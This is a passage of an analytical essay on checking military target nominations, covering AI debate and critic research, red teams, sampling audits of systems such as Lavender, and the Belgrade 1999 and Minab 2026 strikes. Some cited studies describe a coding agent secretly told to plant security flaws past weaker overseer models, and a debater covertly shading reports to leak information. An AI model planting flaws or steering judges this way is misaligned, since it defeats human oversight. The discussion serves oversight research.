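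Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote gave the best human result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges gained less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models were already right most of the time, so they had less room to improve than the people did. In panels of identical AI judges, a judge who was alone in having the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it. A command that wants to put an objection before a panel would do better to use several officers who vote separately than several copies of one model that discuss it.

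### Critics who are free to agree

Standard debate assigns each side a position. If a command assigned a critic to oppose every nomination, and 900 out of 1,000 were valid, the critic would be arguing against a valid nomination 90 percent of the time. Approvers would soon learn to discount its objections. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with the proposer, which makes its objections more informative. Suppose such a critic objects to 80 of the 100 invalid nominations and 90 of the 900 valid ones. It would object 170 times and be right nearly half the time. Of the 830 nominations it let pass, 20, or 2.4 percent, would be invalid.

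A critic with this freedom might also miss problems that an assigned opponent would have looked for. Someone who must find fault with every folder has to spend some time on those that look sound, including those with old but tidy records. A command could address this by requiring the critic to search for objections to every nomination while allowing it to report that it found nothing serious.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a method that lets both sides change their answers. Two models with different answers to an expert-level exam question look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each turn, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they agree, the judge normally accepts their answer, and if they don't, the judge chooses between them. Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method.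 With standard debate they were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random.

Looking for a crux could save a lot of work in reviewing the compound. The analyst and the critic may agree on the trucks, the walls and the intercepted call, and disagree only on who owns the trucks. A drone crew could then follow one truck home to help find out.

The method's accuracy is roughly the chance that both models settle on the right answer, plus the chance that they still disagree multiplied by the judge's chance of picking correctly when they do. In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements, both models might end up right in 55, both wrong in 20, and still divided in 25. A judge who guessed in those 25 would be right in about 67 or 68 of the 100. The paper calls the 20 cases in which both models settle on the wrong answer the "agreement trap". The judge is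 unlikely to correct these errors because no dispute remains to prompt a closer look.

The trap is probably worse in target review than in the experiments. The study covered only questions on which the two models started with different answers and at least one was right. This left out cases in which both start with the same wrong answer, as an analyst and a critic would if they had read the same outdated record. The study also assumed that the models reason honestly. An approver told that the critic had "resolved" its concerns about the compound would want to know whether new evidence had resolved them or both sides had gone back to the old database entry.

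### Accurate statements that still steer the approver

Rules against false statements still let debaters choose which true statements to make. Suppose the trucks came on eight nights out of thirty. Using only authentic images, the analyst can show the trucks on those eight nights, and the critic can show an empty yard on the other twenty-two. If both sides have access to images from all thirty nights, the approver will probably hear about both the trucks and the empty yard. But if the software selects the images that both sides receive, its selection may go unchallenged.

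*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a subtler problem, in which the judge reaches the right verdict but still learns something that one side chose to convey. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any report that looks inaccurate. The judge can only estimate the true probability from a sample, so a challenge succeeds only when the error exceeds a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can shift each number slightly in one direction without losing the debate.

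The pattern of shading can reveal information about a separate question that the judge was never asked to consider. Doubling the size of the shading roughly quadruples the information revealed, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until nothing about that question is left to reveal. Each report stays within the rules, so an opponent who examines them one at a time finds nothing to object to. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds to catch shading that persists in one direction. This limits what the debater can do but gives the judge more work.

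They measure how much information the debate discloses, not whether it would mislead a person, and they ran no experiment with people, so the parallel with targeting is loose. Still, an approver who correctly approves the compound after a presentation that is mostly about night-time trucks, and barely mentions the two witnesses who saw rockets, may come to think that trucks at night are strong evidence and apply that belief to the next fifty nominations. A reviewer who checks each presentation for accuracy will find nothing wrong, but comparing many presentations with their folders would show whether staff, or the software, regularly leave out the same kind of evidence.

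### Red teams and devil's advocates

Armed forces had human critics, called red teams, long before they had AI ones. A red team's job is to challenge a plan or an assessment, often by taking the enemy's point of view or arguing for another explanation. The case for using one in target review became much stronger after a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed such a car by drone for about eight hours and mistook ordinary activities, such as loading containers of water, for preparations for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children according to Lawfare.

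Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported in November 2021 that the strike resulted from execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. Drone video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said stressed that this was easy to miss unless a viewer was looking for it. He recommended, among other changes, that strike cells include a red team whose members would question the prevailing interpretation as events unfolded.

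A critic might well have helped in Kabul, because some of the contrary evidence was on the crew's screens. A person told to look for children would have been more likely to notice one than a person watching for a bomb. The critic could also have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above, and whether anything in the video ruled that out. But the crew believed an attack was close, so an objection would have had to come quickly. The critic also could not have learned who Ahmadi was from the video alone, and would have needed to call his employer or ask a source on the ground.

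In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which aimed to reduce misidentification across US operations by countering cognitive biases, through methods that included red teaming. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the plan was intended for a large war as well as for counterterrorism. The Trump administration later cut the staff who worked on civilian harm.

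David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, doubts that such measures can work in a war with a major power. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commanders in a war with China might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. A human red team could examine only a small share of them. He also thinks excessive caution has led to deaths. In 2015, planners told him that a strike in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, and he says restrictive rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He blames the rules rather than red teams, and nobody can know how many lives a strike on Omar would have saved. But delays caused by a critic can also do harm, so an evaluation would have to count the valid targets that got away as well as the invalid ones the critic stopped.

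No public study has made that comparison for strike cells. The Pentagon had not released its investigation of the Minab strike by late September 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether a red team had looked at that target.

Israeli military intelligence has had a standing critic for much longer. After failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, it set up a small review department, often called the devil's advocate unit or *Ipcha Mistabra* (Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely"). Its officers write papers that argue against the prevailing assessment and can take them to the head of military intelligence, so a superior further down cannot simply suppress an objection. The unit is publicly known for its work on strategic questions, such as whether a neighbour is preparing for war, not for reviewing individual targets like those on Lavender's list.

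The unit's record shows that a critic can achieve little if nobody acts on its findings. Israeli media have reported that the head of the unit warned superiors in the weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that they were underestimating the danger. Senior officers still believed that Hamas did not want a major war. The unit's successes are harder to judge, because nobody investigates an assessment that officers quietly correct. The unit's warnings could also have been wrong often enough over the years that ignoring one seemed reasonable.

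In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that groups thought more productively when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone had been told to argue the opposite case. A red team member who objects to every strike because the job requires it is easy to discount, and so is an AI critic that opposes every nomination. Commanders may listen more closely when an imagery analyst who rarely objects does object to the compound.

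### Maven's search for problems in the intelligence

After Minab, the US military gave some of this work to software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from September, says that Central Command, working with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, has made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The platform, which helps to assemble the case for a strike, can now also recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies and inconsistencies. It also helps analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before authorising a strike.

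This is closer to AI critique than to debate, because the software raises a problem and people decide what to do about it. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases.

In 2025, before the strike, Palantir engineers demonstrated a related tool, a "collateral concern check" that searches for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings within a set distance of a proposed target. The user chooses the distance, the data to search and how often to run the check. The search always includes the no-strike list, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this list can be out of date. Palantir therefore wants to add sources such as phone locations, recent photographs, and reports from aid workers and news organisations. Another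 Palantir application uses AI to look for signs of civilians in this material, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects what it finds.

No published figures show how often Maven's new function finds real problems, how many false alarms it raises, or how many targets commanders have dropped because of it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic before anyone relies on it, by measuring whether it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims. Central Command could run this test on old nominations that were later confirmed or disproved. If analysts working alone caught as many of the bad nominations as the software did, the software would probably add little. If the software caught more but analysts dismissed its warnings without opening the records, the command would need to fix how analysts use it.

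### What a critic can find in the same databases

A critic that reads the same records as everyone else can still find many problems that people miss because they are tired, rushed or already convinced. In the compound case, it could notice that the coordinates in one report fall outside the wall, that two reports of rockets copy the wording of an earlier one, or that the folder contains no picture of a rocket.

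The critic could also catch records that are visibly old. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that both databases with information on the Minab site indicated that the information needed updating before use. Software can check every nomination for such a notice. Deciding what to do next is harder, because many old records are still correct.

In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 invalid nominations rest on an out-of-date record, and the error rate after one review is 7.1 percent. If the critic flags all 60 but also flags 300 of the 900 valid nominations because their records are equally old, only one in six flagged nominations is invalid. The results depend on how the command responds to the flags.

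| Response to 360 flags | Invalid targets approved | Valid targets approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 65 | 855 | 7.1% |
| Reject every flagged target | 8 | 570 | 1.4% |
| Send a drone to every flagged site | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Send the same number of drones to random sites | 49 | 855 | 5.4% |

The drone figures assume that new pictures let reviewers catch 80 percent of the invalid targets photographed, without changing how many valid targets they reject. Rejecting every flagged target gives the lowest error rate but also rejects another 285 valid targets. When drones are available, the critic helps by showing where new evidence would be most useful. A command with too few drones for 360 sites could start with flagged sites that other evidence also links to civilians.

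Some evidence exists in places the critic cannot access. Harici also reports that an intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the Minab site in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. A source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* likewise said that a surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. A critic limited to that database would have missed the analyst's note however well it reasoned, while a much simpler program with access to both tools could have found it.

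Public sources can fill some of these gaps. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag discrepancies for a person to examine. This helps because errors in the map and the database have different causes. But a new school in a poor district may be missing from the map, and an armed group could register its rocket store as a clinic. If commanders always rejected a nomination because of such a listing, enemies would have good reason to create more of them. A discrepancy should therefore lead to another look at the place, not automatic rejection of the nomination.

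Satellite images may offer the best chance of finding something new in material that the military already holds. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the people who build target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs for missing subtle changes at the site. Semafor describes this as an error that AI would be unlikely to make. Software can compare this year's image with one from ten years ago for thousands of sites. But we can only guess whether Maven would have recognised this change, and computer vision has had uneven results in unfamiliar terrain. A new wall or a painted playground is also much easier to see than a change of tenant. If the rockets left the compound and a grocer moved in, the building might look the same from above.

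When no record of a change exists, a critic can only point to evidence that should exist but is missing. It might point out that a rocket store should have guards, and that nobody has reported any. An approver could then ask for several days of drone video. Using a different language model as the critic would not help much here, because it can't correct a false entry in the folder that both models have read. It may still catch a mistake the first model made in summarising the folder, since the two have different weaknesses.

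Even a successful objection may not stop the same target from being nominated again. Suppose Maven flags the compound on Monday, an analyst confirms that it is a grocer's, and the commander drops it from the list. Maven can't correct the authoritative database, so the compound stays listed as "weapons storage" until someone with the authority to change the entry does so. Another command searching the database for weapons stores on Thursday could nominate the compound again, and its approver would depend on the critic raising the same objection and on somebody checking it again.

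## Checking a sample of nominations

A commander who relies on a critic still doesn't know how many wrong targets get past it. A team can estimate the error rate for the whole chain of software, analysts and reviewers by spot-checking approved nominations, ideally with new evidence. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many nominations the team checks, and hardly at all on how many the command approves.

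### What a clean sample can show

If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − e)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5 percent. For all but tiny samples, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A team that checks 300 nominations and finds no errors can therefore rule out error rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. It cannot rule out a rate of 1 percent, which would mean 50 wrong targets if a command approved 5,000.

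Rare errors are harder to find. An error that occurs once in 1,000 nominations has a 26 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 300. Mistaking a school for a military building may well be that rare. If so, a command would have a 41 percent chance of completing three such audits without seeing a case, and would need to check about 3,000 nominations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

A sample with no errors can also hide a high error rate in one type of nomination. If only 15 of the 300 nominations checked rested on records more than five years old, the error rate for nominations of that type could still be as high as 18 percent.

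Sampling doesn't correct many errors either. If 50 of the 5,000 approved targets are wrong, a team that checks 300 will find about three of them and leave about 47 on the list.

### The reported audit of Lavender

The army reportedly based its trust in Lavender on a check of this kind. According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged it right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

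Abraham gives no exact sample size. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the 95 percent interval for the error rate would be about 7 to 14 percent. With 50 mistakes among 500 people, it would be about 8 to 13 percent. At the reported peak of 37,000 marked people, an error rate of 10 percent means 3,700 were wrongly marked, and the interval from the 300-person sample gives roughly 2,600 to 5,200. These figures count people on a list, whether or not they were killed, and the Israeli military denies that such a list existed. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that without privileged access it is difficult to identify what part a decision support system played in any particular use of force.

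A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but there are more serious reasons to doubt the 90 percent figure. One is that intelligence staff judged which nominations were correct, and Abraham's account doesn't explain what evidence they used. If they worked from the same phone records as the software, they could easily have repeated its mistakes about who was carrying a phone. If they missed a third of the mistakes, the real error rate was 15 percent, not 10. They could also have erred in the other direction, by counting a real militant as a mistake because his file contained little evidence.

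The audit's result also depended on how the staff defined a correct nomination. Abraham describes the audit as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. An auditor who defined affiliation that broadly would have counted a police officer on the list as a correct nomination. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or another tool built on the same technology, learned from a set of labelled suspects and a much larger set of unlabelled people. Developers can train a system this way without confirming that anyone is a civilian, so the army may have had few confirmed civilians to test it on.

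The sample also came from one moment in the war. One source said that in the following weeks the military loaded tens of thousands of marked people into the software that tracked them to their homes. Much of the population was moving, and another source said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, so a match between a man and a phone that was correct in October could be wrong by December. Abraham's sources disagree on the dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, in which case much of it took place before the audit had produced a result.

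Finally, the audit measured accuracy at the score threshold in use at the time, and officers later lowered that threshold on days when they were short of targets. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people score above the original threshold, and 10 percent of them are wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 percent are wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list rises to 19 percent, even though the software is unchanged and the audit was accurate when it was done. To keep the figure current, the army would have needed to check a new sample of the added names each time it lowered the threshold.

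### Why a good average does not verify one target

One of Abraham's sources explained the policy by saying that an officer might be unsure about a particular man, but "you know that statistically it's fine". The senior officer B. went further and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grieving officers who picked targets by hand might well have been wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

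Auditing a sample of nominations can help show which method of choosing targets makes fewer mistakes, but the legal duty is to do everything feasible to verify each target. The audit contains no information about a particular man unless he was in the sample. If an analyst could find out in five minutes that his phone had changed hands, that check is still necessary, whatever the audit found about several hundred other people. Human Rights Watch also objects that a suspicion score creates a presumption that someone is a lawful target, whereas the laws of war presume that people are civilians.

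Checking each person would not produce certainty either. The audit can help a commander decide how much more evidence to require, for example by showing that most mistakes involve shared phones, but analysts would still have to look for that evidence in each case.

### Estimating, deterring and training

Spot checks can estimate an error rate, deter carelessness or dishonesty, and supply verdicts for training a model. Only the first use applies to a fixed classifier. It gives the same score to the same data whether or not anyone audits it, and the audit results don't change it unless developers retrain it.

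Auditing a sample of nominations deters people from taking shortcuts, and might deter an AI agent that can weigh the risk of detection. Suppose an analyst can save an hour by copying an old source line without opening the source. If the audit team checks one nomination in twenty, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once the penalty for being caught is worse than twenty hours of work. The team should draw the sample after approval, because an analyst who knows which nominations will be checked can be careful with only those, and the audit will then understate the error rate. But the threat of an audit does little to prevent honest mistakes, because an analyst who believes the old database entry sees no reason to behave differently.

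In training, developers use the verdicts to change the system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to write legal contracts. Their debate method would show a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, but a model that kept inserting bad clauses would keep losing reward.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use one model instead of two debaters, because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. Their model, the prover, supplies a conclusion and the many answers it relies on, which come from a person or a database. The checker picks some of these answers at random, checks each directly with the person or database, and confirms that the prover asked the right questions. In the harder case, where later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send a checksum, a short summary that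 makes it difficult to alter the answers afterwards.

The method requires a "robust" conclusion, meaning one that doesn't change if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If a conclusion stays the same despite errors in 5 percent of its answers, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 5 percent to change it, and 59 random checks have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If the conclusion depends on every answer, somebody has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can avoid this problem for all computations.

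The nomination of the compound, with its eight claims, is fragile in this sense. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. For the compound, the extra answers would have to come from separate observations, not from more people reading the old database entry. The method also treats the database's answer as correct by definition, so it cannot catch an outdated entry.

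### Human checking as an interactive proof

Chen and colleagues build on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. A good protocol has completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning that the verifier seldom accepts a false claim. In the ideal case that *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes, both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the number of rounds of questions grows. If a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each round, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten rounds.

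Human verifiers misread documents and get tired. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with two bounds in each round. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the round with a probability of at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by the inverse of this number after each passed check. The reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 percent. A single failed check ends the review with a rejection.

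In the main example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one of them, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks before accepting the schedule, and it would be far easier to check all 100 requirements once. A true claim also has to pass every check, and with a 10 percent chance of human error in each, the theory gives practically no assurance that it will.

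Random checks work much better when a single error affects every test. To check the claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random string of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results will differ at least half the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human reliability, a reviewer who runs five such tests will accept a wrong product at most about 3 percent of the time and a correct one at least 91 percent of the time.

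A target folder is more like the schedule. With eight claims and c at 0.9, the reviewer would need 26 random passes, so it makes more sense to check all eight claims and recheck the hard ones. For longer folders, Zhang and colleagues let the reviewer mix random checks with follow-up questions about anything suspicious. These questions may well find more errors, but they provide no guaranteed evidence. If only a fifth of the organiser's rounds are random, the required number of passes rises from 332 to 1,663.

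To use this method, a command would need a list of requirements complete enough that every wrong nomination breaks at least one. It would also need a value of c that held for tired officers with difficult folders, rather than an average from a training course. Above all, it would need reliable records to check against because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, checking a source does not show that the source is right.

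Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without the prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 percent of a stronger model's wrong initial answers unchanged, and 67 percent of its right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was correct.

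### Deciding when a system should hold back

A system can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. To set the confidence threshold for abstaining, developers usually start with cases whose answers they know. For a targeting system, these would be past nominations that somebody had confirmed or disproved. Developers try different thresholds on these cases and, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), choose the most permissive one at which an upper bound on the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

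The test is hard to pass with few such cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) had between 60 and 350 cases for each threshold, about as many as the reported audit of Lavender. Certifying an error rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence required an observed error rate below about 2 or 3 percent. In four of six runs with one model, no threshold passed.

Abstention also depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that analyse satellite images and other geographic data, under conditions that differed from their training. On average, the models made high-confidence errors on 9.9 percent of the test samples, and deferring low-confidence cases to a person could not catch these. The figure was 14 percent for models first trained on images of the Earth and 6 percent for those first trained on ordinary pictures. A classifier trained on desert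 images and used over a city may therefore mislead the approver most when its confidence score is high, because the score gives no reason to look closer.

Another problem is that analysts can revise a rejected nomination and submit it again, which gives a bad one several chances to score well. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, a bad nomination has about a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that draft, test and revise their own work. Its method compares each new score with those from a pool of past failures that had also scored well, adds up the evidence over successive attempts, and releases the output only when the total crosses a fixed threshold. This limits the chance of release on tasks the system cannot reliably solve, however many attempts it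 makes.

A command would need its own pool of convincing nominations that turned out to be wrong. The guarantee holds only if these nominations are at least as deceptive as future failures. For example, a pool of misidentified vehicles would be a poor guide to errors caused by an out-of-date record of a compound.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to adjust a system's caution as results come in. Several overseers score each proposed action against a safe default, such as doing nothing, and actions whose scores differ greatly from the default's incur a penalty. The penalty gets heavier after every mistake and slightly lighter after every safe action. With a target mistake rate of 5 percent, 19 safe actions cancel out one mistake.

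They tested this on 300 software problems. A coding agent proposed three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, each shown only a few files, acted as overseers. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose a flawed solution in 5.0 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent when always choosing the most thorough solution. This caution reduced the share of problems solved from 29 to 14.3 percent, not much better than the 12 percent achieved by always choosing the most cautious option.

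In targeting, the safe default would be to refuse the strike, which is not always harmless. The method also requires finding out whether each action was a mistake. The guarantee still holds if this feedback is somewhat delayed or contains random noise that averages out, but not if mistakes go undiscovered, because these always make the recorded error rate too low. If investigators found only half of the wrong strikes, a system that held the recorded rate at 5 percent would allow a true rate of 10 percent. If they found none, the system would count every strike as a success and keep becoming more permissive. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

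### Sampling more heavily where the risk is higher

Random checks don't have to be spread evenly. Suppose a fifth of a command's nominations rest on old evidence or involve targets close to civilians, and 20 percent of these are wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is then 6 percent. The table shows what a team with time for 100 checks could expect.

| Checks on higher-risk / other nominations | Wrong nominations found, on average | Approximate 95% margin on the overall rate |
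|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 (proportional) | 6 | ±4.4 points |
| 40 / 60 | 9.5 | ±4.0 points |
| 80 / 20 | 16.5 | ±5.7 points |

Moving some checks to the higher-risk group finds more errors and makes the estimate slightly more precise. Moving most of them there finds the most errors but leaves the team knowing less about the remaining nominations. Whatever the split, the team has to weight its results by the size of each group. Otherwise, the 80/20 split would give an estimated error rate of 16.5 percent, almost three times the real one.

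Nominations need extra checks when the evidence is old, because a mistake is more likely, or when civilians are nearby, because a mistake would do more harm even if it is no more likely. It would be better to record the two groups separately, so that a low error rate near civilians doesn't hide a high one among old records. The checks should also match the risk, so the team needs a recent observation of how the building is used when the record is old, and a new count of the people who live and work in the area when civilians are nearby.

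Some checks should always go to nominations that look safe, because US vetting doctrine assumes that commanders can tell which ones are risky. A large enough random sample of the apparently safe nominations tests that assumption. If 20 checks found no errors, the error rate among these nominations could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 error-free checks, that upper limit would fall to 5 percent.

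## Two wrong targets that passed review: Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026

The compound with the old database entry is invented, but US forces have hit real protected buildings in much the same way. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. The Belgrade bombing happened long before the Maven Smart System existed. The CIA director publicly explained that bombing eleven weeks later, but the Pentagon has kept its investigation of Minab secret, so most of the details about Minab come from officials who spoke anonymously.

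### How the Chinese embassy became a target

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained to a House committee how the error happened in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). In March 1999, US intelligence officers began considering an attack on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. They knew its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for an air strike. In mid-April they looked for the address on two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997, but none showed the headquarters.

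An officer then estimated its position using "intersection" and "resection", techniques the US military teaches for locating distant or inaccessible points on land. These techniques give only an approximate position, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim bombs. The building the officer picked was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

A nomination like the one for the compound makes eight claims, and the first to fail here was the location. Tenet maintained that the directorate itself was a legitimate target. A reviewer could have confirmed everything the nomination said about the directorate's role in the war without being any more likely to discover that the location was wrong.

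The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings. Nobody at any of them explained or asked how the officer had found the building. The package that left the agency contained no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

The CIA normally advised on which kinds of target mattered most, or commented on targets that others had chosen. Its military support office had never before helped approve a nomination that the agency had proposed and assembled entirely by itself, and the agency had no procedure for its officers to follow.

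### Why the database checks missed it

Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other off-limits places near the coordinates. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old location, about four miles away, so the search found nothing. The collateral damage assessments relied on the same incomplete data and also found no sensitive buildings. Satellite images of the embassy showed no flags, seals or clear markings.

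Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those an imagery analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this process circular. It could show that the two records agreed, but not that either was right.

Tenet said that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake, which is true only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer had picked an ordinary office block, even a perfect no-strike list would not have included it, and the bombs would have killed office workers. A better list would not have fixed the unsound method of finding addresses.

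Many people in the US government could have corrected the databases. Officials had visited the new embassy several times, and some intelligence employees knew where it was. A 1997 report gave the right address, but it was about something else and nobody copied the address into the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so places that were not targets got little attention. When resources were tight, database upkeep was often the first thing cut, and staff widely saw it as unrewarding work.

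### One officer's doubts

One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. The nomination was outside his usual job and he had heard of it by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate's headquarters a block away. On Tuesday 4 May, he phoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for two days of training. He did not yet know that the headquarters was on the list for attack.

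He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the strike was that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday. A second officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The officers in Europe later said they took him to mean that the building, even if it was not the headquarters, still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target.

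The CIA's inspector general found that the analyst's concerns went unheeded, The New York Times reported in 1999. Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, was more lenient. After his committee interviewed the officers at both ends of the calls, he provisionally blamed simple miscommunication. Both descriptions fit Tenet's account, in which the officer relied on phone calls to colleagues at his own level and nobody took the problem to a senior manager who might have stopped the strike.

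His warning was also vague. He thought the bombs might hit some unidentified building, but he did not know it was an embassy. A listener could easily have taken this as a minor question about which of the directorate's buildings was which. If reviewers had been giving a probability for each claim, he could have given the location a low one without knowing what was there.

Many Chinese officials suspected that NATO had hit the embassy on purpose. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government the official American explanation on 17 June, in a presentation published as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). Tenet had a reputation to protect, but his account is more credible because it puts much of the blame on his own agency. Goss's committee also studied the original targeting documents, and he too said that nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy.

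In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia* (Hamre, 1999), the deputy defense secretary pledged to change targeting procedures. Tenet promised faster procedures for urgent database updates, reports whenever a foreign embassy moved, and requests to other governments for the locations of their buildings in future conflicts. Most of his specific measures concerned embassies, but he also said that the agencies would give more priority to keeping databases current, the promise that would have mattered in Minab.

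### How the school in Minab stayed on the target list

By 2016, a wall separated the school from the naval compound. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used commercial satellite images. The walls and separate entrances appear to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

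In 2019, an analyst reportedly noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the targeting database. In July 2026, 25 US senators cited this press report and two others, all with the qualifier "if accurate", in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). According to the second report, staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. According to the third, the system warned that the intelligence behind the targets was dated, and people ignored the warnings for "expediency".

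The five-year rule for target graphics should have made at least one of the later reviews routine, because about nine years passed between the school's separation and the strike. It is unclear from the press reports whether the reviewers overlooked the school or saw it and left the entry unchanged. Better training might help reviewers who overlook things, but reviewers who saw the school would have needed an easier way to change the record or a stronger reason to do so.

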